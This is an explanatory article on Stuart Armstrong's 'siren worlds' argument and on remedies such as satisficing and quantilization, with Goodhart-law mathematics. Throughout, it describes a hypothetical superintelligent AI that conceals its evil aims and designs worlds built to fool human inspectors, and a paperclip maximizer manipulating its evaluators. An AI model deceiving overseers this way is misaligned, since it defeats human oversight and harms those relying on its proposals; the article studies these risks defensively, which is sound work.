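# Limiting optimization over presented futures as a defense against siren worlds

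## How a bad future can win a human's approval

Limited optimization over presented futures is a family of rules for choosing among possible futures without taking the one that looks best. The rules apply when an AI system or a mechanical search shows people possible futures, the people approve one, and that future comes about. People can judge a future only by what they can see of it, so one that looks wonderful to everyone who examines it may still be terrible. Leaving the final say to humans makes the arrangement look cautious, but it does not remove this risk.

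Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued for such rules on the grounds that an unrestricted search for the best-looking future is dangerous whatever test the humans apply, and that weaker searches are safer. Armstrong was a mathematician then working on AI risk at the University of Oxford. A *world* here means a complete possible future, described in enough detail that someone could inspect it and then bring it about. The *presenter* is the AI or search process that shows worlds to people. Each world has a *judged score*, which is how good it looks to the human judge, and a *true value*, which is how good it would be by the judge's own values if the judge knew everything about it. The danger arises because the judged score and the true value can differ.

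### An honest AI with one choice left to it

The AI in Armstrong's thought experiment is superintelligent and actively evil, rather than careless or badly programmed. It has hidden that it is evil, which he thinks any AI would have reason to do, since seeming harmless helps with nearly any goal. Its makers have nevertheless confined it to the role of an oracle, a system that answers requests and does nothing else. They ask it to design worlds and require an implementation pathway for each, meaning the steps that would create it. A human inspects the worlds, and if the human approves one, its pathway runs.

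The setup also assumes that pathways run perfectly, so the human gets exactly the world on offer, and that the constraints on the AI force it to do all of this honestly. The AI cannot slip an extra step into a pathway, and it controls only which worlds to show.

These assumptions are generous to the humans, which strengthens the argument. Armstrong sets aside lies, sabotage and botched execution, which anyone overseeing a real machine has to worry about. The AI can still do enormous harm by designing what he calls a siren world, which scores extremely high with the inspector while hiding terrible features.

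An AI could crudely win approval for a bad future by attacking the inspector's nervous system. If some pattern, such as a series of coloured flashes, can disable human judgment, the AI fills the world with it. Armstrong spends more time on a subtler method, which he could imagine working on himself and many of his readers. The world looks complicated and rather frightening at first, with a hint of something that deserves a second look. The inspector digs, finds patterns, and begins to feel that they are learning from this world what goodness is, including values they had never managed to put into words. Each doubt leads to more digging, which resolves it in the world's favour. The suffering is hidden at a level of complexity that no human mind will reach. Inspecting the world more thoroughly doesn't help, because the inspector only sees more of what the AI prepared.

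One reader objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes and search through them. Armstrong answered that the problem could arise on a smaller scale, when people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of a choice it proposes, glance at the result, and approve or refuse. Even a single such proposal can be a siren. The same reader asked why anyone would let an untrustworthy AI explore futures at all, since if people could trust it, they could ask it to study human culture and explain what it had learned about the good. Armstrong accepted this as another argument against relying on AI that is constrained but unfriendly.

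### Why closer inspection does not settle the matter

Armstrong calls everything the human uses to rate a world the "inspection criteria." These include the human's values and preferences, the places they look, their follow-up questions, the summary statistics, and any clever plan for finding out what is really going on. He claims that these criteria will always be much simpler than the world being inspected.

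Suppose a complete description of a world consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, and the inspector has time to ask 100 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^1000 possible worlds and at most 2^100 possible sets of answers, so each set of answers fits an average of at least 2^900 worlds. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. An AI that knows how the inspector works can pick a set of answers that will delight the inspector, then choose any world that produces those answers.

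The count does not prove that any of those worlds is hideous, because facts about a world are related, and an inspector can infer a good deal about the rest from a hundred well-chosen observations. But Armstrong also judges that a future universe is so large that a superintelligence could probably fit a tremendous amount of misery into it without changing the parts the inspector sees. He makes an exception for criteria so good that they already solve the problem of what is valuable, but people who had such criteria would have solved the problem of building a friendly AI and would hardly need the inspection.

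Adding tests changes which world wins the search, but the winner is still selected for its performance on the tests. The humans might first apply a summary formula, then run a deeper automated check on the worlds that pass, then look briefly at the survivors for obvious mistakes. Armstrong treats the three stages together as another set of inspection criteria, so the search now looks for the world that satisfies the formula, passes the check and appeals to the inspector. One commenter proposed that the AI deliver its designs in an open format, so that people or other AIs could establish whether the inhabitants were really free or only appeared to be. This would exclude worlds that fail the new check, but the search would still select the winner partly for passing it. The problem is greatest when the search is exhaustive. If the search covers few worlds, an extra test may simply remove the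 bad ones among them.

### Goodhart's law and four ways to overrate a world

Armstrong describes the problem as a version of Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart: once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure. The measure here is the judged score. The law covers several different failures, and a later taxonomy by the researcher Scott Garrabrant separates them:

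- In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some random error, so whoever picks the highest measurement tends to pick a lucky error along with it.
- In *extremal* Goodhart, measure and goal go together over the ordinary range, but the relation breaks down among the extreme cases that a strong search turns up.
- In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent with aims of its own knows which measure is in use and makes sure that whatever serves those aims scores well.

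A world can score higher than it deserves in at least four ways, which differ in who or what produces the error. In causal Goodhart, an intervention changes the measure without changing how well the goal is met.

When an evil AI designs a siren world, the presenter is at fault. The AI intends harm, knows the inspection criteria and builds a world to satisfy them, which is a straightforward case of adversarial Goodhart. It makes the humans' error in judging that world as large as it can. If it also knew the humans' rule for choosing among futures, it could build its whole list around that rule.

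Armstrong then considers a search with no AI involved. If a superintelligence could design a siren world, that world is among the possibilities whether or not anybody designs it. A blind search through every possible world will eventually reach it, and an inspector who takes the time to examine it will be fooled as before. Nobody has to intend this error, because it results from searching every world and choosing the top scorer. This is extremal Goodhart, since siren worlds are very rare and matter only because they rank so high. Armstrong concedes that they may not be the main hazard of a blind search. A siren world needs both the misery and a vast apparatus to conceal it, so worlds that are equally seductive and truly good might well outnumber it. If sirens were the only danger, choosing the top scorer might be more likely to yield a real utopia than a siren.

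One commenter on Armstrong's post described a case between the designed siren and the accidental one. Suppose one of the decisions under review is whether to buy shares in a small AI company, and the money leads, years later, to a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine can make them only if it is built, and it could manipulate the inspector with little effort, so it arranges its world to impress the inspector. This is another case of adversarial Goodhart because, although the people running the search are honest and the search is blind, one of the candidate worlds contains a deceiver. The machine may not need the inspector's approval. If the inspection consists of viewing a random spot on Earth, the machine could cover the planet with billboards giving reasons to build it and instructions for doing so.

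A marketing world ranks high because a process has optimized it to impress the judge. No one intends harm or deliberately hides misery in it. A commenter in the thread explains that siren worlds are optimized to be bad and to hide it, while marketing worlds are optimized to appear good and any badness is a side effect. The selection pressure itself causes the error. According to Armstrong, a neutral AI asked for the world that people will rate highest will produce a marketing world.

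Armstrong explains why a marketing world should be worse than a real utopia by imagining two superintelligences competing for the highest score on a known scale. One has a population of independently happy people whom it does not aggressively compel. The other has human-like puppets, and no outside observer can detect that it controls them. The second should win, because it can make its population do, and appear to feel, whatever the scale rewards, while people in a real utopia do not constantly display their happiness for possible observers. Armstrong therefore expects the inhabitants of a marketing world to be under discreet but total control. This is also an example of extremal Goodhart, because people who look happy are fairly often happy in familiar societies, but the highest-scoring worlds are unlike any of those societies. Several commenters disputed his answer to the separate question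 of how reliably a very high score goes with a bad world.

One of them suggested that the problem was overfitting, which in machine learning means that a model fits random noise in its data. Armstrong thought the comparison was close but inexact, because the process behind a marketing world fits human approval, which is a real target but the wrong one.

Noise can mislead an inspector as well, though, and it accounts for the remaining case, which his post leaves aside: a world overrated by chance. Perhaps the inspector happened to look at an unusually pleasant street. Suppose that 100 worlds all have a true value of 50, and that the inspector's scores miss by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 75 on average, and the world that received it is still worth 50. More generally, let true values follow a bell curve with average *m* and variance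 *v*, and let the errors follow one with average zero and variance *e*. The expected true value of a world with score *s* is then

*m* + (*s* − *m*) × *v* / (*v* + *e*).

If *v* and *e* are equal, one should expect half of a high scorer's lead over the average to be luck. This is regressional Goodhart, and the error comes from the inspector scoring inconsistently and the highest score being picked. The chosen future is then a disappointment, usually a mild one, which a second, independent inspection would probably reveal. A second inspection does not help in the same way with a siren or marketing world, because the features that earned the score are still there.

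That difference affects how to classify the cases. The commenter who first applied Garrabrant's taxonomy to Armstrong's post placed the evil AI under adversarial Goodhart, and siren and marketing worlds without builders under regressional Goodhart, extremal Goodhart or both. Armstrong replied to a different part of the comment. It seems more accurate to place the builderless worlds under extremal Goodhart and reserve regressional Goodhart for errors that repeated inspection would average away.

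### The origin in indirect normativity

Armstrong got the idea of searching through all possible worlds from a scheme by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. The scheme uses an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines this as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of stating them directly. Christiano (2012) worked out a precise version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He thought it was the first exact specification of a goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible results, though not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

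*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog essay, outlines a way to define an AI's goal. One makes a mathematical model of a single human brain and specifies an environment in which the modelled person spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good. The AI's goal is the utility function, a numerical rating of outcomes, that this person arrives at. This defines the function without anyone having to compute it, much as one can define the number of primes below some gigantic bound without counting them. The hope is that the AI could at least approximate the function.

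That outline involves no search through worlds for the most attractive one, as a commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out. The commenter calls the scheme "my original proposal", so he is evidently Christiano. He wrote that its only brute-force searches were for formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, as a kind of idealized induction. He also asked why the search should be more powerful than the evaluation. Armstrong replied that a powerful search presupposes only a powerful AI, while an excellent evaluation presupposes that somebody has essentially solved the problem of specifying values. He added that his worry was about optimization and search in general. Christiano disagreed, answering that neither part presupposes an AI when the whole process is hypothetical and serves as the definition of "good".

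Christiano seems to be right about his own scheme, and the thought experiment does not refute it. But the exchange shows that Armstrong's argument depends on the search being stronger than the judge. This is the case whenever a person reviews the output of a machine that can consider far more options than the person could ever understand.

### The proposed remedies

Another early commenter said siren worlds were why they had never treated "what a human would think of a world", when seen through some fixed window, as a workable definition of good. Armstrong replied that he found constrained search and satisficing the interesting part, since they might make such an approach usable after all. Satisficing means taking an option that passes a fixed bar instead of seeking the best one, and in his version the humans pick at random among all the worlds that pass. First-past-the-post search, which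 a commenter called Lumifer suggested, examines worlds in random order and takes the first that passes the bar. Best-of-*n* draws a limited number of worlds at random and takes the one with the highest judged score. A search over realistic worlds considers only the futures that follow from a short list of actual decisions. Quantilization, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed later, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a base distribution, the probability distribution that supplies candidates before any selection.

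## When choosing the best-looking future makes things worse

All of these remedies steer people away from the world with the highest judged score. If that score is the best information they have, avoiding the top-scoring world helps only if, somewhere near the top of the ranking, a higher score goes with a lower true value. Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that he had not shown this, and later mathematical work supports it only under particular conditions.

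### Two peaks in different places

One commenter pictured two functions over a landscape of possible worlds. Function A is a world's true value, which nobody can write down. Function B is its judged score, and people accept a world when B passes some threshold.

The commenter began by arguing in Armstrong's favor. While the threshold is low, B is a decent guide to A, and raising it improves the average world that passes. But a high enough threshold excludes the worlds that score best on A, leaving only worlds that do extremely well on B and not so well on A.

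But this doesn't show that anyone should lower the threshold. The world that scores highest on B may not score highest on A, but it need not score badly on A either. A lower threshold lets in worlds that are better than that one by the standard of A, but also worse ones. If B is the best available estimate of A, the commenter argued, the world that scores highest on B is still the best bet, even when everyone can predict that it will be a marketing world.

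In a simpler model from the discussion, A and B are unrelated among the acceptable worlds. Suppose equal numbers of those worlds have true values of 20, 50 and 80, whatever their scores. The top scorer might be worth only 20, but its expected value is 50, the same as that of a world picked at random. If anything, this model understates the value of maximizing, since people design B to approximate A and some of the relation should survive. Anyone who argues against picking the top scorer therefore has to show that the relation turns negative at the top, not just that the score stops being informative there.

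Another reader complained that the whole argument was just a warning against maximizing the wrong thing, and was told that nobody had the right thing to maximize. The reader accepted this but still disliked remedies that seemed to consist of doing the wrong thing less effectively. The lack of a perfect score explains why people must use a flawed one, but not why they should choose a future that scores lower on it.

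### Apples and bananas

Armstrong agreed that A and B peaking in different worlds does not by itself make the top-scoring world bad. But he argued that a world at the peak of B has probably put effort into B that could have gone into A. In his example, A is apples and B is bananas, and the world that grows the most bananas probably grows no apples.

Suppose a world has 100 units of effort to divide between the two crops, and each unit yields one fruit. People need both, so the true value is the smaller of the two crops, but the inspector counts only bananas. A world with 30 bananas and 70 apples is worth 30, and one with 50 of each is worth 50. Up to 50 bananas, the inspector's count ranks worlds correctly. But a world with 80 bananas is worth only 20, and one with 100, which gets the highest score, is worth 0. Above 50, each extra banana replaces an apple that people needed more, so the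 count ranks these worlds in reverse order.

The damage depends on what people value. If they simply want as much fruit as possible, every world in the model is worth 100 and maximizing bananas does no harm. It does harm only if the score omits or undervalues something that more bananas cannot replace. The search must also have run out of ways to improve both crops at once. A badly run farm can grow more of both, so a search that starts among wasteful worlds will raise A and B together for a while and begin to trade one for the other only when the waste is gone.

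Adding apples to the count does not necessarily solve the problem. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies scores that rise with everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget and is scored on both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. The paper proves that some score rises with both meals and satisfaction but still ranks first the combination people like least, out of all those that the budget allows and that waste nothing. This holds even if that combination sacrifices satisfaction completely. The theorem does not show that people are likely to end up with such a score.

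A commenter identified a weak point in Armstrong's reply, which is that asking for fewer bananas does not produce apples unless something else is producing them. In the model above, all the spare effort goes into apples. Suppose instead that there are 100 crops, 98 of them worthless. A random world with 50 bananas spreads its other 50 units over the remaining 99 crops, so on average it grows about half an apple. Its true value is about 0.5, compared with 0 for the banana maximizer, so asking for fewer bananas gains almost nothing.

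A commenter suggested that Armstrong's argument may implicitly take "randomly" to mean "weighted by plausibility." Worlds are more plausible if people with human preferences would act to bring them about, so those preferences shape the candidates before anyone scores them. Most candidates will then contain apples, because people grow apples. Human preferences don't shape the world at the peak of B in this way. A rule that relaxes the search therefore relies on the information about true value already in the base distribution, and it gains little if there is none.

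### Disappointment without harm

A more familiar reason to distrust the highest-scoring option is that part of its score is probably luck. In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the "optimizer's curse." It occurs even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning that overestimates and underestimates cancel on average, and adding more options of the same kind increases the expected overestimate of the winner.

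The highest-scoring world can still be the best choice even if its true value falls short of its score. If a score is the sum of true value and error, and these are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a world that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2 and one that scores 8 has an expected true value of 4, so more selection still raises the expected true value.

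*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) attributes this to how quickly the tails of a normal distribution thin out. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above the average, fewer than 1 in 100 reach 5. Extremely lucky errors are so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a fairly good world and a fairly lucky error. Anyone whose inspector makes only errors of this kind should therefore search as many worlds as they can.

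### Errors with heavy tails

Now suppose that the inspector occasionally blunders. In 99 cases out of 100 the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, as before, but in the remaining case the standard deviation is 100. True values still have a standard deviation of 1. The expected true values are then as follows:

| Judged score | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 |
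| 8 | almost 0 |

A score of 8 is far more likely to come from a blunder than from an exceptional world, so someone choosing between a world that scores 5 and one that scores 8 should choose the one that scores 5.

Thomas and Kwa proved a general result of this kind for errors with heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but not nearly as rare as under a normal distribution. Write *V* for the true value and *X* for the error, so that the judged score is *V* + *X*, and let the two be independent. The theorem has two conditions:

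- *X* is subexponential. Roughly, when two independent errors of this kind add up to something enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous by itself. Power laws and log-normal distributions have this property.
- Very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. For some power *p* greater than 1, *t*^*p* × P(*V* > *t*) / P(*X* > *t*) goes to zero as *t* grows.

Then, as the threshold *t* goes to infinity,

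E[*V* | *V* + *X* ≥ *t*] → E[*V*].

The expected true value of a world that passes an extremely high bar falls back to the average of all the candidates. A total of *t* can come from a huge error in an ordinary world, from moderately large amounts of both, or from a hugely valuable world with an ordinary error. The two conditions make the last two cases negligible compared with the first, so only a huge error can lift a world over the bar. The world's own value then barely affects whether it passes, which makes passing almost no evidence of that value.

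Thomas and Kwa also proved a converse. If the error has lighter tails than an exponential distribution, and true value has no upper limit, then expected true value grows without limit as the bar rises. What people should do at the top of the ranking therefore depends on how often the inspector makes errors so large that nobody may have observed one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined that question for the models that score answers when companies train AI on human ratings.

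The decline can begin early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed true values spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent errors that follow a power law. As selection tightens, the expected true value climbs, drops sharply and ends where it would have been without any selection. For errors of this sort they suggest not selecting a smaller fraction of the candidates than

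√(1/*ρ*² − 1),

where *ρ* is the correlation between score and true value over all candidates. With a correlation of 0.9, people should keep roughly the top half. With 0.99 they can go down to the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995. An inspector whose scores correlated at 0.99 with the truth would look superb in any ordinary test, and could still mislead people who were only as selective as a competitive university.

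### Why independent error cannot do worse than average

When El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the power-law case harmful, they are comparing very strong selection with moderate selection. Compared with no selection, selecting with independent error does not lower the average true value, however heavy the error's tails are. Thomas and Kwa leave the proof as an exercise, and it is short. If the error is fixed at any value *x*, a world passes the bar *t* when its true value is at least *t* − *x*. This condition removes only the less valuable worlds, so it cannot lower the average. Since this holds for every *x*, it holds overall.

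One reader objected to the word "catastrophic" because an outcome as good as not optimizing at all leaves everyone where they started. The reader also worried that an AI company might take the theorem as a licence to go ahead at full speed. The reply was that the word alludes to "catastrophic forgetting," in which a machine-learning model loses its ability at an old task when it learns a new one. Another point in the reply was that if a superintelligent system's unselected behaviour amounts to putting the world into a random state, the average outcome would be a global catastrophe anyway.

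That disagreement is about the base distribution. If the candidates are all physically possible arrangements of matter, a random one is presumably lifeless, so falling back to the average means losing everything. If they are futures that would follow from ordinary human decisions, the average looks something like the present.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, build their account of catastrophe on a similar contrast. In their example, a humanoid robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an equally random function of what its camera sees would instead rearrange the world to get the highest-scoring images, and the result may look nothing like the world people know.

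The score in that example is unrelated to human values, yet maximizing it is far worse than acting at random. The commenter who said that maximizing an unrelated score does no harm on average was comparing a maximizer with a random picker that chooses from the same acceptable worlds. In the robot example, random behaviour almost always leaves the world roughly as it was, while a capable maximizer can reach outcomes that random behaviour would almost never produce. Most of those outcomes are bad for people, and one of them is likely to get the highest score when the score is arbitrary.

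Marklund and colleagues prove that under their conditions a sufficiently capable maximizer needs an impractically large amount of information about human preferences to be safe. Their main theorem makes the severe assumption that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, although a second version lets people generalize within groups of similar outcomes. They also prove that even with very little information about preferences, some score combined with some limited amount of optimization beats the baseline, provided that some of the baseline options are better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' law, but it does not include a method for finding the right amount of optimization.

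### How selection does real harm

Choosing the best-looking world can give a result worse than the average candidate only if the evaluation error depends on the world. Thomas and Kwa expect it to, because plans that are more complicated or more heavily optimized probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are also harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post thought independence implausible for the simpler reason that usually reliable signs and judgments can fail in some worlds. Smiles usually indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more imitation humans than real ones. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. Siren worlds are an extreme case, with large positive errors because they hide something terrible.

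An inspector can be unbiased at every level of true value and still lead people to disaster. The solution to another of Thomas and Kwa's exercises shows how. True values are symmetric around zero, so extremely good and extremely bad worlds are equally rare. The inspector scores every good world correctly. A bad world with true value *v* has an even chance of scoring *v*²; otherwise, the inspector errs by the same amount in the other direction, so the errors at each true value average zero. A world worth −10 thus has an even chance of scoring 100.

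If people accept any world that scores at least 0, the expected true value is 0.33. Raising the minimum score to 1 increases the expected value to 0.67, so a little selection helps. But a minimum of 4 reduces it to −1.3, and a minimum of 100 reduces it to about −11. At a minimum of 100, a good world qualifies only if its true value is at least 100, which is vastly less likely than a bad world being worth −10 or less and winning the toss.

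El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the damage can be unlimited even if the errors have the same variance at every level of true value, as long as their tails are thicker for worse worlds. In an example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), true value is never negative, but the measure tends to overrate worse worlds more, so maximizing it drives true value down to zero, its minimum.

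Cross and colleagues show that a single scoring mistake can lead an AI to choose the worst future. In their railway example, two trains approach a junction and an AI controls two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is the setting that makes the trains crash. The AI gives the first three settings the same scores but gives the crash a 1. A test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of the settings will pass this AI, which will then crash the trains. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one wrong score among them could still lead to a crash. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that however strict the test, some way of scoring worlds passes it and still ranks the worst world first, because the error can be confined to a range of worlds too small for the test to catch.

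They add that their spike is not particularly natural, and that most natural scores that pass a strict test are probably well aligned with people's values. But the spike shows why the amount of searching matters, since an exhaustive search is certain to find it and a random sample of worlds will almost certainly miss it.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ran a simulation in which the top-scoring option was bad, although they had not deliberately included a bad one. They sampled 100,000 versions of a simple algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure of satisfaction underestimated this drift, but its correlation with true satisfaction across all versions was 0.8. The version with the best measured result, 61,099, had a true result of 986, less than 2% of the best true result available. They regard this as suggestive rather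 than compelling evidence, which seems right for such a small model.

### Correcting the scores and then maximizing

An alternative to the rules that stop short of the top-scoring option is to correct the scores first and then take the best option. Smith and Winkler proposed this to deal with the optimizer's curse. The chooser starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good options of this kind are before anyone inspects them. The chooser then treats each score as evidence about that option's value, works out the expected true value given that evidence, and takes the option with the highest result.

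If the prior and the size of the errors are the same for every world, and both are normally distributed, the correction shrinks all the scores towards the average in the same proportion. The same world still ranks first, but its expected value is lower than its score. The correction can change the choice when some worlds are harder to judge than others. For example, if true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a strange world that scores 4 with an error variance of 4 has an expected true value of 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8. A familiar world that scores only 2, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected true value of 2 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.6. A maximizer that corrects the scores therefore chooses the familiar world. It also chooses a score of 5 over a score of 8 in the example of the inspector who sometimes blunders. Ordinary maximization can therefore achieve much of what Armstrong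 wanted from restraint, if the maximizer has enough information about the errors.

Armstrong himself later explored this approach in posts from 2018 and 2019, including *When Goodharting is optimal*. He argued that maximizing expected value can work well if the AI properly accounts for what people know about their own uncertainty. The result depends partly on whether the true values have a reasonable probability in the AI's prior and whether returns diminish, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

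The orchard example shows why both matter. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that people care only about bananas and a 40% chance that they care only about apples. If every fruit counts as much as the last, *x* bananas and 100 − *x* apples have an expected value of 0.6*x* + 0.4(100 − *x*) = 40 + 0.2*x*. The best choice is then 100 bananas, despite a 40% chance that they are worthless. If value instead grows with the square root of the crop people care about, diminishing returns make the maximizer hedge without being told to, and the best choice is about 69 bananas and 31 apples.

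Suppose that people need both fruits, as in the original model, but the AI assigns this a 10% probability and assigns 90% to the possibility that only bananas matter. Planting only bananas has an expected value of 90, against 50 for an even split, so the AI plants only bananas and the people get nothing they value. It would switch to the even split only if it assigned the truth a probability above one half. That threshold would be lower if planting only bananas could leave people much worse off than an empty orchard would, but only if the AI knew about that risk.

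So the corrected maximizer needs information about what people might care about, how fast the returns diminish, how the errors grow in unfamiliar worlds, and how common deceptive worlds are at each score. Suppose one world in a million is a siren, every siren scores 100, and only one world in a billion is both truly good and scores 100. Then a world that scores 100 is a thousand times more likely to be a siren than to be good. A maximizer that accounts for these frequencies will choose a lower-scoring world, while a maximizer whose prior contains no sirens will treat the score of 100 as strong evidence that the world is good.

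A very large search also makes mistakes in the prior dangerous. If the prior wrongly implies that some strange kind of world is easy to judge, the scores for those worlds are corrected too little, and those worlds rise to the top of the ranking. The corrected score is in effect another set of inspection criteria, and a strong enough search will find worlds that meet them without deserving to. Correction is probably the better method where people have good records of past errors, as they might for investments or building projects. Nobody has such records for entire futures. Taylor's quantilization is meant for that situation, because it limits the expected damage even from worst-case errors that choosers cannot locate in advance.

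## Accepting any future that passes a fixed bar

Satisficing, or accepting any world above a fixed bar, requires less knowledge than correcting scores because people don't have to estimate their own errors. How well it protects them still depends on what those errors are.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea in 1955. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) describes Simon's agent as having an "aspiration level" and searching until some alternative meets it. Simon wanted to explain how people decide when they lack the information and computing power to find the best option. Armstrong uses the rule for a different reason. The worlds at the top of the ranking may be traps, so he would have the inspector stop early even if searching further took no effort.

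### Drawing at random from the worlds that pass

In Armstrong's version, a world passes if the inspector would call it "pretty cool" or "really great." Taken literally, picking at random among all the worlds that pass means examining every possible world, including the sirens, and then trusting an inspector who has seen the sirens to still choose at random. Lumifer's first-past-the-post search avoids this by having the inspector go through the worlds in random order and stop at the first that passes. Armstrong added the suggestion to his post and agreed that it was better than his own idea of taking the best-looking world from a limited sample.

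Each passing world is equally likely to come up first, so both procedures select it with the same probability. That makes the risk easy to calculate. Let *a* be the fraction of worlds that are acceptable, meaning that they pass and really are good, and let *b* be the fraction that pass but are bad. The first draw ends the search with a bad world with probability *b*. If the first world fails, which has probability 1 − *a* − *b*, the second draw gives the same chance again, and so on. The total chance of a bad pick is

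*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)²*b* + … = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Each draw ends the search with probability *a* + *b*, so the inspector examines 1/(*a* + *b*) worlds on average.

In the discussion under his post, Armstrong supposed that one world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a siren or marketing world. First-past-the-post search would then pick a bad world about once in 10^20 attempts. Each attempt would examine 10^100 worlds on average, which no one could do, but the example shows that the risk depends on how common bad worlds are relative to acceptable ones, not on how high they score. A siren that scores far above everything else is no more likely to be picked than a world that barely passes, whereas an exhaustive search for the top scorer would pick that siren every time.

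### Why a higher bar can be more dangerous

Both *a* and *b* change with the height of the bar. Suppose that out of a billion worlds, a million are good, a thousand are siren or marketing worlds that score above 99 out of 100, and the rest are poor worlds that mostly look poor.

| Bar | Good worlds that pass | Poor worlds that pass | Siren and marketing worlds that pass | Chance of a bad pick | Average draws |
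|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000,000 | 9,000,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 60 | 900,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 80 | 99,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 90 | 9,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 99 | 250 | 0 | 1,000 | 80% | 800,000 |

A bar of 40 leaves most of the inspector's judgment unused, since it accepts millions of worlds that a slightly stricter inspector would reject. Raising the bar to 80 removes them. Raising it further removes good worlds while every siren and marketing world still passes. In general, raising the bar increases the risk of accepting a bad world whenever it removes a smaller share of the bad worlds than of the good ones. One commenter on Armstrong's post inferred that asking for more makes a horrific world more likely, and called this counter-intuitive.

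A fixed bar is still subject to Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which Garrabrant wrote with David Manheim, models a regulator who permits every state whose measured value reaches some threshold, and finds that this is enough selection to produce regressional and extremal effects. The theorem in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also applies directly, because it describes the average true value of worlds that score at least *t*, which is the value a satisficer with a bar of *t* should expect. Kwa and colleagues also extend their heavy-tail result to selection that conditions on a large score.

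With the inspector who blunders badly in one case out of a hundred, raising the bar can soon make the result worse. If true values average 0, the expected true value of a random world that passes is 1.24 with a bar of 2, 1.36 with a bar of 3, 0.72 with a bar of 4 and 0.12 with a bar of 5. A world that scores exactly 5 has an expected true value of 2.3, but a bar of 5 also admits worlds that score 50 or 150, and about 96% of the worlds that pass it do so because of a blunder.

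This inspector therefore also benefits from a ceiling. With the bar at 3, rejecting every score above 6 as too good to be true raises the expected value from 1.36 to 1.74. A ceiling works against blunders because they scatter scores widely. It would do much less against an AI that knew about the ceiling and could design a siren to score just below it.

### Are bad worlds that pass really rare?

A reader asked Armstrong why a deliberately random choice should be better than a judgment distorted by hidden errors. Armstrong answered that siren and marketing worlds are rarer than truly good ones but rank higher. The case for satisficing depends on the claim that they are rarer, which Armstrong supports only by observing that they have to meet very specific criteria.

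That argument is reasonable for worlds with elaborate machinery for impressing an inspector, but a world can also pass and be bad because it lacks something the inspection never covered. Another commenter pointed out that Armstrong's argument seemed to need the premises that any test omits something vital and that most worlds passing the test lack whatever it omits. If the second premise is true, *b* is much larger than *a*, so a random choice among the passing worlds will probably be bad, which weakens the case for satisficing.

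A commenter on *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* argued that the things people value tend to come together. Someone who asks for a fast, efficient and durable car will not get one shaped like a brick, even if they forget to mention aerodynamics, and a society with freedom, education and fairly shared wealth would probably also have little crime. Armstrong replied that the world highest in one good need not be high in another. This supports satisficing, which accepts any world that passes the bar instead of looking for the highest. But another of his replies is a problem for both satisficing and maximizing. The commenter had suggested asking for a low abortion rate, and Armstrong answered that this might produce a world with no humans in it. Such a world would pass a fixed bar on the abortion rate, and a search for the lowest rate could also select it.

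One way to exclude worlds like that is to set several bars. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon thought it more realistic for an agent to have a separate aspiration level for each attribute, so someone choosing a house might set separate levels for price, floor size and number of rooms. In the orchard example, a bar of 80 bananas admits only worlds worth 20 or less, while requiring at least 30 of each fruit admits only worlds worth 30 or more. With separate bars, a surplus of one good cannot make up for a shortage of another, as it could in the restaurant's score. But people still have to know that apples matter in order to set a bar for them.

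### Worlds run by an almost-friendly AI

A commenter in the same thread gave a more specific reason to expect many bad worlds to pass the bar. Some futures will contain a powerful AI whose makers tried to give it human values and got part of them wrong. Such worlds might look as attractive as siren or marketing worlds. The commenter argued that they would also be common, because people are more likely to botch an AI's values than to get them exactly right. In that case satisficing would not work. Armstrong replied only that this was an interesting thought.

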